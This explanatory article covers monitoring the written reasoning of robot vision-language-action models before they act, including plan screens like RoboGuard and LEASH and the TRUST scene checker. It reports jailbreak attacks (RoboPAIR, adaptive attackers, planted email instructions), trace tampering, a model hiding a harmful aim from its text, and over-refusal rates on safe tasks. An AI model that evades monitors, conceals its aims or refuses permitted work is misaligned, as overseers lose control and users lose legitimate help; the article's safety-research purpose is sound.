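# Monitoring a robot's written reasoning before it acts

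## Robots that write out their reasoning before they move

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot motion. Some VLAs write a few sentences about the scene and the next step before producing the motion. Engineers added this text mainly because it helps robots with unfamiliar tasks, but another program could also read it and intervene before the arm or the car moves.

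A monitor is a separate program or model that reads the robot's written reasoning before it moves and can let the motion proceed, stop it or change the text. Developers already advertise this possibility. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the technical report on a driving model, lists runtime safety cross-checks and monitoring among the advantages of reasoning in words. Whether a monitor could catch unsafe behaviour in time depends largely on how these models work and where their text comes from.

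### From camera image to motor command

Most VLAs begin as a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about pictures. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, the instruction becomes a list of tokens (words or fragments of words), and a language model reads both and predicts the next token. To make the model control a robot, engineers let some tokens stand for numbers. In OpenVLA, a widely used open model, an action is seven tokens, one for each dimension of the motion, and each token stands for one of 256 values. The network then learns to output the actions in recorded demonstrations, which usually show a person steering the robot by remote control.

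Many newer models produce an action chunk, a short run of motor commands that the robot executes before it queries the model again. With or without chunks, a plain VLA outputs only numbers for an overseer to read.

A reasoning VLA puts text in between. It produces an intermediate plan or description, called here the reasoning trace, and conditions the motion on it. With o for the observation, ℓ for the instruction, r for the trace and a for the action chunk, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, write the arrangement as a product of two probabilities:

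$$p(r, a \mid o, \ell) = p(r \mid o, \ell)\; p(a \mid r, o, \ell)$$

The model first generates a reasoning trace from the camera image and the user's instruction. It then generates an action chunk from the trace, the image and the instruction. Yin and colleagues argue that each step is easier to learn than mapping the image and instruction directly to actions. The underlying vision-language model has already learned a good deal about describing scenes, and stating the next step narrows down which motion is wanted.

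The formula is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any joint distribution, including one in which the action does not depend on the trace at all. The second factor is also conditioned on the image and the instruction, so the model can always choose a motion from those without using its own text. Experiments disagree on how often models do this.

Yin and colleagues' 2.9-billion-parameter model, DeepThinkVLA, is a good example. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) prints the trace the model wrote when instructed to "turn on the stove" in a simulated kitchen. The model wrote that the stove was at the right-middle of the table, that its knob needed manipulating, and that the robot arm was at the top-centre, ready to interact. It then wrote "The immediate goal is to rotate the knob", followed by a one-line command to turn it.

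After writing the trace, the model fills in 70 numbers, seven for each of ten time steps. Six of the seven move and rotate the hand, and the other controls the gripper. The model writes the text one token at a time but produces all 70 numbers in a single pass. The simulator carries out the ten steps, the camera takes a new picture, and the model writes a new trace. Trinh and colleagues capped each attempt at 300 steps, so an attempt can include up to 30 traces.

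The trace doesn't specify the robot's speed, the path of its elbow or whether anything is on the burner. Many motions fit the sentence about the knob, and only some of them are harmless.

### Two places to read the text

A monitor can step in at either of two points, when a single model has written its trace before a chunk of actions or when a slow planner hands a list of steps to a separate controller. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on its robot models, describes a system with both.

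Its example is a user who asks a robot to pack a suitcase for London. A planning model, the orchestrator, looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, decides which clothes to pack and sends instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" to an action model, a VLA. The action model breaks each instruction into segments of a few seconds. With its thinking mode on, it can also write out small motions, such as "close the gripper", before it acts. A monitor that reads this trace would get more detail about the robot's motions than one that reads the orchestrator's instructions.

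At the hand-off, the action model gets its task from the sentence it receives, so a monitor can withhold the task by blocking that sentence. The text is coarse, though, and a harmless instruction to pack a jacket doesn't specify how the arm will swing on its way to the wardrobe. The trace describes the motion more closely. But the model that wrote it still has the original instruction and the camera image in its context, so deleting a bad sentence from the trace doesn't remove the inputs that led to it.

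Intervening between the reasoning and the action is also harder in practice than diagrams of these systems tend to suggest. DeepThinkVLA normally generates the reasoning trace and the chunk of actions in one call, with no pause for anyone to intervene. To edit traces, Trinh and colleagues had to split the process into two calls, discarding the actions from the first and decoding new ones from the edited text in the second. In Alpamayo-R1, the component that produces the trajectory uses the numbers that the language model stored while processing the images, the car's recent motion and the text, not the printed sentence itself. A monitor can therefore block the car's planned path by withholding it, but to correct the path it has to rewrite the text and run part of the model again.

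Not every model writes a new trace for each chunk. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) use a model that decides when to switch between writing and acting, so a single plan may cover a long and variable stretch of motion. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) kept the higher-level parts of the trace fixed for five steps at a time to save computation. In both designs, the robot sometimes acts on text that describes an earlier moment.

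### Where the traces come from

Robot datasets rarely contain reasoning. They contain images, instructions and the motions of a human operator who did not narrate them, so another model usually writes the reasoning text afterwards.

For DeepThinkVLA, Yin and colleagues selected the frames where the gripper opened or closed, since these tend to mark the boundary between subtasks. They had a large vision-language model in the cloud write a short description and a next subgoal for each. A smaller local model, trained on the results, annotated the frames in between. This produced 273,465 annotated frames from one set of benchmark demonstrations, and DeepThinkVLA learned to imitate them. Zawalski and colleagues used one model to describe the scene, another to draw boxes around the objects, a script to work out which way the arm was about to move, and Google's Gemini model to write the plan. Wu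 and colleagues also had Gemini write the plans, then checked them all by hand. For Alpamayo-R1, people wrote or verified roughly a tenth of the reasoning traces, and models such as GPT-5 wrote the rest.

In all of this training data, the motion came before the explanation. Gemini received the arm's actual direction of movement before it explained why the arm should move that way. The human and machine labellers of driving clips had to draw the causes from the two seconds before the decision, a sensible rule that keeps future events out of the stated reasons, but they identified the decision itself from the six seconds that followed. At run time, the model has to write the explanation before the robot moves. A trace is therefore best understood as a prediction of what an annotator would have written about a similar demonstration, and calling it the robot's thoughts assumes a good deal more.

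The annotators' instructions also affect what the traces contain. Yin and colleagues told the cloud model to keep each description to fifty words, tag every relevant object with its position, and not state whether the previous step had succeeded or failed. A model trained on such text will seldom write that something has just gone wrong, so a trace that mentions no failure is weak evidence that the previous step succeeded. Most traces also name only the next subgoal. When Yin and colleagues audited 1,000 traces from the finished model, only 36.7% contained words from two or more stages of a manipulation, such as grasping and then placing. The formats of Zawalski and Wu include the whole plan each time, which gives a reader more warning.

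Imitation is often followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. DeepThinkVLA's reward had two parts, one for completing the task and a small one for keeping the trace in the right format. Neither part rewarded the trace for being true. *VLA-Thinker* (2026) is trained similarly, first on synthesised traces and then with a reward for task success. This training can make the text more useful to the model, and Yin and colleagues report evidence that it does, but a false sentence that accompanies a successful grasp gets the same reward as a true one. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 went further by also rewarding the quality of the reasoning, as graded by another large model, and the agreement between the reasoning and the trajectory. The reward for agreement is the more relevant one for a monitor, because it directly trains the property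 the monitor relies on.

The traces can still be useful for oversight despite their second-hand origin. A monitor can use any text that predicts what the robot will do, sincere or not, and text learned by imitation might predict this quite well. Zawalski and colleagues found that their traces often matched the executed actions, but warned that the model could write one plan and carry out another. Because the traces are learned by imitation, we should expect trouble in situations unlike the demonstrations, where the model has no example from the annotator or the operator to imitate.

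### From language-model planners to thinking robots

The planner's step list is the older of the two kinds of text. From about 2022, researchers used large language models to break household requests into subtasks, which separately trained controllers carried out. Zawalski and colleagues point out that the reasoning in those systems covered subtasks but not low-level control.

VLAs, which Google's RT-2 made popular in 2023, dropped the intermediate language. Zawalski and colleagues put it back in 2024, inside the controller. Before it outputs an action, their embodied chain-of-thought model restates the task, writes a plan, picks the current subtask, names a direction of movement, and gives pixel positions for the gripper and the objects. This takes about 350 tokens per step, compared with seven for OpenVLA. In real-robot tests of generalisation, the added reasoning raised OpenVLA's success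 rate by 28 percentage points. Much of the later work builds on this paper and repeats its two claimed benefits, that people can read the trace to diagnose a failure and edit it to correct one.

By 2025 the large companies were also building robots that reason before they act. *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025), published that September, presents thinking before acting as a main feature. It describes a robot that sorts laundry by colour and reasons at several levels, from which bin takes white clothes to how to reach a sweater. The 2026 generation, Gemini Robotics 2, includes a planner called Gemini Robotics ER 2. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the planner as a high-level brain that can hand motion to any lower-level VLA and works out the next step while the robot is still performing the current one. This overlap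 might help a monitor, which could read the next instruction before the robot is ready for it, but it also leaves fewer pauses in which a check could run without delaying the robot.

Driving models developed in a similar way. NVIDIA published Alpamayo-R1 in 2025 and renamed it Alpamayo 1 in January 2026. Alpamayo 1.5 came out in March, followed by the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights were released in August. These models first write what NVIDIA calls a chain of causation, a short text that links a driving decision to what the cameras saw, and then output a trajectory. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), an overview of the family, states that they are "cloud-side teacher models, not in-vehicle runtimes". Although the Alpamayo-R1 report describes road tests on a real vehicle, the intended product is a smaller student model that learns from the teacher and runs in the car. Results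 about Alpamayo's traces therefore apply to the teacher, and a student trained only to copy trajectories might not write traces at all.

### The models and tests that recur

Researchers have run many of the relevant experiments on two model families, largely because their weights are open and their reasoning traces are plain text. They usually use DeepThinkVLA for robot arms and often use Alpamayo 1.5 for driving. Alpamayo 1.5 has an 8.2-billion-parameter language backbone and a 2.3-billion-parameter component for motion. By default, it takes in 0.4 seconds of history from four cameras and outputs a reasoning trace and a 64-point path covering the next 6.4 seconds. Its training data included three million reasoning traces. Its published scores warrant caution because NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), repeats the Alpamayo-R1 report's figures for gains in reasoning quality and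 consistency, beside a leftover note reading "TODO: update the number when have 10B model".

The arm experiments mostly use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose four suites have ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the goal is always to put a bowl on a plate, and the instruction specifies which of two identical bowls to move. In LIBERO-Object, the robot has to put a named item into a basket. LIBERO-Long consists mostly of compound tasks in nine different scenes. LIBERO-Goal has ten different goals in a single scene, so the model cannot work out what to do from the image alone. Trinh and colleagues rightly emphasize this last point. In the other suites, a model can often succeed from the image and habit, so an experiment there may find that the text hardly matters only because the tasks didn't require it.

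DeepThinkVLA completes 97.0% of LIBERO tasks, which leaves little room to measure improvement. LIBERO-Plus makes the tasks harder by varying seven factors, including the camera angle, the lighting, the wording of the instruction and the robot's starting pose. The model completes about 79% of these harder tasks overall, but only about 41% of those that change the starting pose.

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source driving simulator, runs models in closed loop, meaning the car moves where the model steers it, other traffic can react, and the next camera image reflects the result. An open-loop test only compares a predicted path with the path a recorded driver took, so only a closed-loop test shows what happens after a monitor intervenes. AlpaSim scores are hard to compare across documents. For example, Alpamayo 1.5 gets 0.81 on its model card and 1.37 in the later overview.

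### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A monitor can miss a bad trace or flag a good one, so it takes two numbers to describe it:

- The detection rate is the share of bad traces that it flags.
- The false alarm rate is the share of good traces that it flags by mistake.

Neither means much alone. A monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate, and the robot never moves.

Small false alarm rates add up when a model writes a trace every ten steps. Take a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of good traces. Over an attempt with 30 traces, the chance of at least one needless stop is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, if the errors are independent. (They probably are not, because neighbouring traces resemble each other, and that would bring the figure down.)

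Most monitors output a score, and the operator chooses how high it must be to raise an alarm. Lowering this threshold catches more bad traces but also flags more good ones. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad trace scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

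AUC makes monitors easy to compare, but it can overstate how useful they are. A monitor that scores one good trace in ten above every bad trace, and the other nine below every bad trace, has an AUC of 0.9. Yet it catches no bad traces at any threshold that keeps the false alarm rate under 10%, and a robot that has to get work done needs a rate far below that. The detection rate at a low false alarm rate is therefore a better measure, where a paper gives it.

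### What a useful monitor needs

Go back to the stove. For a monitor that reads the trace to prevent an accident there, four things have to be true together.

The monitor can catch a danger only if the text reveals it. If a plastic bowl is sitting on the burner and the trace mentions only the knob, the trace describes what looks like an ordinary kitchen task. The method can't work on models that use latent reasoning, because they do their intermediate computation in numbers instead of words and leave no text to read.

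Monitoring a robot's written reasoning only works if the text determines how the robot moves. Otherwise, the monitor could approve a plan to turn a knob while the arm does something else, and correcting the text would not change the motion.

The check has to finish before the robot executes the chunk, or at least before the chunk does any harm.

Monitoring also works only if nobody has tampered with the text. An attacker might alter it through the instruction, something placed in view of the camera, or the software that passes the trace between stages. A monitor can then read the altered text accurately and still misjudge what the robot will do.

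Strength in one of these conditions does not make up for weakness in another. If each condition held in 90% of dangerous situations (an invented figure) and failed independently of the others, all four would hold in about 66%. The monitor would miss the remaining third even if it judged everything it read correctly. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because an attacker who knows about the monitor will look for situations in which a condition already fails.

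## Screening a written plan for danger

Plan screening means reading a robot's written plan to judge whether carrying it out would be dangerous. It is the most direct use of the robot's written reasoning, and researchers can test much of it without moving a robot. A plan can be dangerous because of the user's request, a single step, or the model's own aims.

Current models can accept harmful requests and plan them competently. If someone tells a robot arm to put a phone in a bowl of water, the plan will list the correct steps, and following them will ruin the phone. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, describes a test called ArmedAgent, in which GPT-6-series models controlled an arm on 36 tasks. Some tasks had malicious users, some had users who didn't notice the danger, and some had instructions planted in material such as emails.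 Human annotators judged the attack successful in 72% to 94% of cases, and the models never refused.

A harmless request can also produce a hazardous step. Warming a plate of potatoes is fine, but not with a metal knife on the plate. Refusing the whole task would be a mistake, because only one step needs to change. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote rules that require their robot safety system to distinguish an unsafe goal from an unsafe way of reaching an acceptable one, and to look for a safer way before refusing.

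The model could also have a harmful aim of its own. A screen can block a plainly dangerous step whatever the model's motive, but a model with a harmful aim might leave that step out of its text. The usual tests of plan safety give no evidence on this, because they use models that are careless or that a user has tricked.

### Rules that ordinary code can check

A plan can reach a good outcome and still be dangerous along the way, so a screen has to look at every step. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) contains a definition that makes this exact. With aᵢ for the i-th step and sᵢ₋₁ for the state of the room just before it, a plan is safe only if

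$$a_i \in A_{\text{safe}}(s_{i-1}) \quad \text{for every } i$$

where A_safe(s) is the set of actions that cause no hazard in state s. The room must also be free of new hazards when the plan ends, so a robot that cooks dinner and leaves the burner on fails.

Screening a written plan is difficult mostly because the danger of a step can depend on the state of the room. Wiping a stove burner is safe when the burner is cold and dangerous when it is hot, but the plan reads "wipe the burner" in both cases. A screen therefore needs a description of the room and has to update that description as it works through the plan.

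The simplest screen is a list of forbidden combinations written in code. Engineers often express them in temporal logic, which adds a few symbols for time to ordinary logic. G means "always", F means "eventually" and X means "at the next step". The rules in *VASO* (2026), a paper on robot skills that software can verify, include these two for a small wheeled robot:

$$G(\text{people observed} \rightarrow X\ \text{stop}) \qquad\qquad G(\text{speed} < 0.5)$$

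The robot must stop at the next step whenever it observes people, and its speed must always stay below 0.5. A person can read these rules, and a program that checks the same plan against them will always return the same verdict.

*Physical Agentic AI* (2026) describes a system built around such a program. A language model proposes plans for a crew of robots, but only ordinary code is allowed to move the robots. The planner's prompt and the code's checks come from the same specifications, so the rules given to the planner always match the rules the code enforces. Persuasive wording in a plan has no effect, because the code only looks up whether each step is allowed.

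The weakness is that somebody has to foresee each hazard and define it in terms that a program can detect. A rule such as "Do not harm anyone" doesn't do this. Even for a fairly limited set of household dangers, Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) needed 41 separate causes of hazard in *CAPSafe*, a benchmark for household robots. Each cause has its own action, objects and dangerous properties, and the researchers acknowledge that their list may omit rare ones.

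### RoboGuard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which is meant to keep the certainty of a logical check without requiring engineers to write every rule. RoboGuard uses a language model to translate a few general rules into specific constraints for the robot's current surroundings. Ordinary code then checks the plan against those constraints.

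In the experiments, RoboGuard started with three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. It also had a list of the commands the robot accepts, such as "goto" followed by a destination. As the robot moves around, it builds a map of regions, objects and the routes between them. A GPT-4o model takes the rules, commands and map as input, reasons through the rules one at a time, and writes constraints in temporal logic. For example, if the map showed a chemical spill in region 2, the model might write G ¬goto(region 2), meaning that the robot must never go there. The model is not given the user's prompt, so a manipulative request can't directly influence it.

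RoboGuard joins the constraints into one formula, φ_safe, and converts it into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that changes state as it reads each step of the plan. If the automaton finishes in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, RoboGuard discards the plan and makes the robot follow the constraints instead.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies φ_safe, whatever the original plan was, but φ_safe may not cover every danger in the room. If GPT-4o leaves out a constraint, RoboGuard will enforce the formula without it. The failures in their tests were of this type. Some scenarios, for instance, depended on recognising that a hammer can be a weapon.

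The tests covered seven harmful behaviours, including blocking an emergency exit and knocking a shelf onto a bystander. Ten phrasings of each request in three kinds of simulated environment gave 210 trials per attack. The robot's planner carried out 1.3% of the harmful requests when asked directly. RoboPAIR, an automated method for writing jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals), raised that to 92.3%, and RoboGuard reduced it to 2.3%. If the prompts led to the same plans with and without RoboGuard, it detected about 97.5% of the harmful ones.

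An adaptive attacker, who designs the attack to get past the specific monitor in use, did a little better. The success rate was 2.5% for an attacker with access to RoboGuard's inputs and outputs, and 5.2% for one who could also see its internal constraints and the robot's map. On a real wheeled robot, the RoboPAIR attack succeeded on all 35 harmful requests without RoboGuard and on none with it.

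Much of this protection comes from the language model's reasoning, which the guarantee doesn't cover. In simulated office environments, 4.3% of attacks got through when GPT-4o reasoned step by step before writing constraints, and 12.8% got through when it wrote them without reasoning first. When it skipped the reasoning and its output was also made more random, 25.7% got through.

There is less evidence on false alarms. RoboGuard let through all ten safe tasks, but these involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, which are very different from anything the three rules forbid. A fairer test would include safe tasks that resemble forbidden ones, such as fetching a hammer for someone who wants to hang a picture.

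One of the real-robot trials shows why a single check at the start isn't enough. The user told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people yet, so RoboGuard had nothing to forbid, and the robot began by exploring as usual. Once the robot had found someone and added them to the map, RoboGuard wrote a new constraint and blocked the robot from approaching them.

### Judging a plan against written principles

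A language model can also screen the plan by itself, checking whether it complies with a list of principles. Robotics researchers call such a list a robot constitution, and Asimov's three laws are the best-known example. This approach handles hazards that nobody listed in advance, but its accuracy depends on the model's judgement.

Google DeepMind built its ASIMOV benchmarks to measure that judgement. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the original one, in which each question describes a context, gives an instruction and sometimes includes a picture. The model judges whether the instruction is desirable, with or without a constitution in its prompt, and is scored on its agreement with human answers.

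ASIMOV-2.0, released later in 2025, covers injury risks, limits specific to one robot's body (such as how much force it may use), and danger that develops over the course of a video. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, summarises the results as three gaps. Models understood danger better from text than from video, none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular body, and small models that can run on a robot scored lower than large ones in the cloud. The first gap is encouraging for a monitor that reads text, but the other two are discouraging because whether a step is safe often depends on which robot will perform it, and a monitor on board would probably have to be small.

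Household tests show the error rates more clearly. *SafeAgentBench* (2024), an early one, tested nine robot agent designs with four language models each, but its tasks took only about three steps in scenes with about four objects. The kitchens in CAPSafe average 96 objects and 12 hazards, and the tasks average about 22 steps. CAPSafe describes everything in text, including each object's material, temperature and cleanliness, so the models don't have to recognise anything in a picture.

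In the simpler half of CAPSafe, a model reads a description of the room and one action and classifies the action as safe or unsafe. There are 500 examples of each. Farag and colleagues report the share of each class that the models got right, which converts directly into detection and false alarm rates:

| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 16.0% |
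| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 10.4% |

The top detection rates are impressive, and newer models exist, but the false alarm rates would make a step-by-step screen close to useless. If errors were independent, a safe 20-step plan would pass Gemini 3 Pro's screen about 0.6% of the time and Qwen3-32B's about 26% of the time. False alarms would be less frequent in real kitchens, because the safe examples in CAPSafe are deliberately similar to the dangerous ones, while most steps in an ordinary plan don't resemble dangerous ones.

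The models' error rates also didn't rise or fall steadily with the severity of the danger. Several models missed a larger share of hazards in the second-highest severity category, such as putting an electronic device in water, than they did on average.

In the other half of CAPSafe, the model writes a whole plan, and a simulator checks each step and the final state of the kitchen. Gemini 3 Pro wrote plans that were both successful and safe for 35.8% of the 243 tasks when its prompt had only ordinary examples. Adding general safety guidelines to the prompt raised this to 67.5%. For a weaker model, Qwen2.5-72B, the same guidelines raised the score from 16.1% to 18.5%, so such guidelines seem to help mainly when the model is already good at applying them.

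Farag and colleagues then had each model review its own plan for hazards and revise it before execution, which is the closest their tests come to a screen. The review gave Gemini 3 Pro its best score, 78.2%, but made GPT-5 mini worse overall. More of GPT-5 mini's plans were free of hazards (70.0%, up from 60.9%), but the share that were both safe and successful fell from 53.1% to 48.2% because many revised plans no longer completed the task. A separate monitor might do better because it would not necessarily miss the same hazards as the planner.

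These scores are somewhat less alarming than they sound, because CAPSafe counts a dirty plate or an open cabinet as a hazard, along with metal in the microwave. Of Gemini 3 Pro's unsafe tasks, 62% failed because of the state it left the kitchen in. Some of those failures were presumably open cabinets, but that category also includes burners left on.

### Supervisors that can do more than refuse

A yes-or-no screen handles the phone in the water reasonably well but the knife on the plate badly. For the knife, a human supervisor would ask a question, tell the robot to take it off the plate first, or come over and help. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can choose among six responses: proceed, refuse, ask for missing information, proceed under stated constraints, recover from a failure, or call a person.

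Their benchmark has 1,092 questions about single images and 540 about sequences of images, taken from AI-generated video and reviewed by five experts. For full marks, a model must choose the right response, identify the danger behind it and propose a workable next action. The table gives results for some current models, with the single-image score first. "Missed danger" is how often the model proceeded when it should have refused, asked a question, set a constraint or involved a person. "Needless caution" is how often it did not proceed when it should have.

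| Model | Full marks | Missed danger | Needless caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% / 61.5% | 4.6% / 3.4% | 49.2% / 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% / 57.2% | 6.5% / 7.0% | 41.7% / 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% / 52.8% | 5.2% / 10.2% | 47.0% / 31.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never went ahead with a request that it should have refused. It was much harder for all three models to avoid needless caution on safe tasks than to recognise an outright harmful request. Training didn't remove the trade-off between missing danger and being too cautious. After Cui and colleagues trained a small model on 40,000 examples, it no longer missed any danger on the sequences, but it showed needless caution on them 71.9% of the time.

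Zhu and colleagues built a supervisor of this sort, called LEASH, and ran it on working robots. A general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra plans the robot's actions, and a faster model scores safety at three points. A task gate scores the user's request, an action gate scores each action the planner proposes, and a commit gate pauses the robot just before it opens the gripper or pours. The task gate can end the task. The other two can only veto an action, after which the planner must propose another or stop on its own. The commit gate is needed because the scene can change after the robot picks something up. For example, a cat may have jumped into the box where the robot is about to release a dumbbell.

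LEASH reduced harm for every model that Zhu and colleagues tested it with. Over 92 simulated tasks, the rate of harmful runs fell from 11.2% to zero for GPT-6 Astra, from 18.5% to 1.5% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 9.1% to 5.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. On a physical arm, Claude Opus 5.5 caused harm in three of 13 runs without LEASH and in none with it. Thirteen runs without harm are compatible with a true harm rate as high as about 21%, so the simulated results are stronger evidence.

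The gates can't be credited with the whole improvement, because LEASH also puts a written safety policy in the planner's prompt, which the unprotected planners did not have. Zhu and colleagues did not test the gates and the policy separately. Judging from their logs, the policy seems to account for much of the improvement. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe requests, and the planner, with the policy in its prompt, refused the rest. Zhu and colleagues also report that, for the two best-protected planners, more than 99.9% of the actions the other gates approved were safe. But those planners rarely proposed anything unsafe, so the figure is weak evidence of how many unsafe actions the gates would catch.

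*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, Google DeepMind's newest benchmark, which also concerns supervision. It measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe calls to the tools that move the robot, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. Google DeepMind reports the scores in a separate safety report, not in the announcement.

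It did publish a chart of two other safety results for Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner in that family. Utomo (2026) lists the figures in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a software company's blog post. ER 2 followed safety instructions 97.9% of the time, compared with 95.9% for Claude Opus 5, 91.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 47.2% for ER 1.6, the planner it replaced. On a test of noticing people within a metre, ER 2 scored 93.0% and the others scored between 51.1% and 83.4%.

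These numbers are far higher than EmbodiSafety's, probably because obeying a stated constraint is easier than working out an unstated one. They also measure the planner's own behaviour, not its ability to catch another model's bad plan. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. Even so, Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits use in safety-critical work, and the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

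### Five steps with a bowl of soup

Suppose that someone working at a laptop asks a kitchen robot for warm soup, and the robot writes a plan. The screen has a description of the kitchen and one relevant rule, that the microwave must never run with metal inside:

$$G\,\neg(\text{metal inside} \wedge \text{microwave on})$$

| Step | What the screen works out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Put the bowl of soup, with its metal spoon, in the microwave | Metal inside, microwave off | Pass |
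| 2. Close the door | No change | Pass |
| 3. Run the microwave for two minutes | Metal inside, microwave on | Block |
| 4. Take the bowl out | Microwave off | Pass |
| 5. Set the bowl down next to the user | Bowl on the table | Pass |

The screen blocks the plan at step 3, and the planner adds a step to take the spoon out before closing the door. A language model with a constitution would very likely flag step 3 too, and might add a warning that the bowl will be hot.

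The screen can still miss the spoon, because neither "put the spoon in" nor "start the microwave" breaks the rule by itself. The screen has to check the two steps together, which is easy with a complete plan but harder with a reasoning VLA such as DeepThinkVLA. DeepThinkVLA's traces mostly name only the next subgoal, so the trace about pressing the start button may not mention the spoon. RoboGuard and LEASH screened planners that choose from named commands or skills, so their results may not carry over to the short traces that a VLA writes between action chunks.

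Step 5 passes, and a more careful reading of the text would not change that. The sentence fits a motion that goes around the laptop and one that carries hot soup over the keyboard. It also fits an arm that moves fast enough to spill the soup, or a gripper that squeezes until the bowl slips. In the LEASH tests without the gates, GPT-6 Astra put a cup of milk in a basket as asked, but carried it directly over a power strip. In a similar simulated task, the action gate rejected a route that took a cup of water over a laptop, and the planner found a detour. The gate could reject the route because it had the route itself and the camera images. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the text of a command is not enough to judge whether it is safe.

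Rules can limit force, speed and path, but a written plan may not include the values needed to check them. VASO's speed limit is clear, for example, but "set the bowl down" gives no speed to compare with it. Researchers therefore check such rules against the robot's motion. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes SAFE-SMART, a method that turns written safety requirements into a form of temporal logic for measured quantities and tests them on the robot's recorded movements. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) also scores recorded movements, but its standard signals don't cover spilled liquids, burns or closeness to people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* similarly recommends using a reasoning model to judge what an action means and separate low-level controllers to prevent collisions and limit force.

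A screen can partly address this by requiring more detail. It could reject step 5 until the planner writes "carry the bowl slowly, around the laptop", which is roughly what EmbodiSafety means by proceeding under constraints. A monitor could then compare the robot's motion with the path stated in the plan. But rewording a step can't prevent some kinds of harm. In the physical trials of LEASH, including preliminary ones, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 both hit the tabletop with the arm, and Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the harm these models caused to unstable motion rather than unsafe decisions.

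## Checking the written reasoning against the scene

A plan can obey every safety rule and still rest on a false belief about the surroundings. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example from the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 in *When Reasoning Helps Action*. The car was approaching a junction to turn left, and the left-turn arrow was yellow. The model wrote "Accelerate to proceed through the intersection since the straight traffic light is green". That light was green, but it was for cars going straight on. Driving through a green light breaks no rule, so a plan screen that checks only the text would pass the sentence.

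A scene check tests whether a trace's claims about the surroundings are true, so it needs the camera images as well as the text. Karnik and colleagues built one called TRUST and tested it on Alpamayo 1.5, which drives a car, and DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. DeepThinkVLA's mistakes were as basic as Alpamayo's. It once wrote that it was holding a moka pot and should put it on the stove, when its gripper was empty. Another time it wrote a plan to open a drawer that was already open.

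### Predicting whether a trace will end up correct

TRUST is a separate vision-language model. It reads the same images as the robot model, together with the words written so far, and outputs one number after each token. The number is an estimate of

$$V(o, r_{\le t}) = \Pr(\text{finished trace is correct} \mid o, r_{\le t})$$

where o is the observation and r≤t is the first t tokens of the trace. Before the first word, V is simply how often the robot model describes this scene correctly. Each new word then moves it up or down. At the junction, "Accelerate" should already lower V, because a car facing a yellow arrow ought to be slowing down. A monitor can therefore raise an alarm before the sentence is complete. It needs no access to the robot model's weights or internal activity.

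To get training data, Karnik and colleagues had the robot model write six traces for each scene, with more randomness than usual. They kept the scenes where the traces contradicted one another and removed garbled text. A vision-language judge, which they name as Claude Opus 5, then compared each trace with the images and labelled it correct, incorrect or unclear. A correct trace had to describe the scene accurately and propose suitable behaviour. After dropping the unclear traces, they trained TRUST on 49,303 driving traces and 47,298 manipulation traces.

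The judge labelled whole traces, but TRUST has to score unfinished ones, so training applied each trace's label to every token in it. This works because many traces begin alike. If 70% of the traces with a certain opening turn out to be correct in similar scenes, the best prediction at that point is 0.7.

TRUST flags a trace when V falls below a threshold δ. Karnik and colleagues chose the δ that gave the highest balanced accuracy on a separate set of scenes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of correct traces that the monitor does not flag.

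On scenes that TRUST had not trained on, it agreed with the judge most of the time:

| | Alpamayo 1.5 | DeepThinkVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Traces the judge called incorrect | 24.1% | 42.8% |
| Agreement with the judge | 88.9% | 85.4% |
| Detection rate | 86.4% | 83.6% |
| False alarm rate | 10.3% | 13.4% |

These results are good for a small model reading free-form text, but about 27% of the driving traces it flagged were correct, according to the judge.

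### Changing the next words

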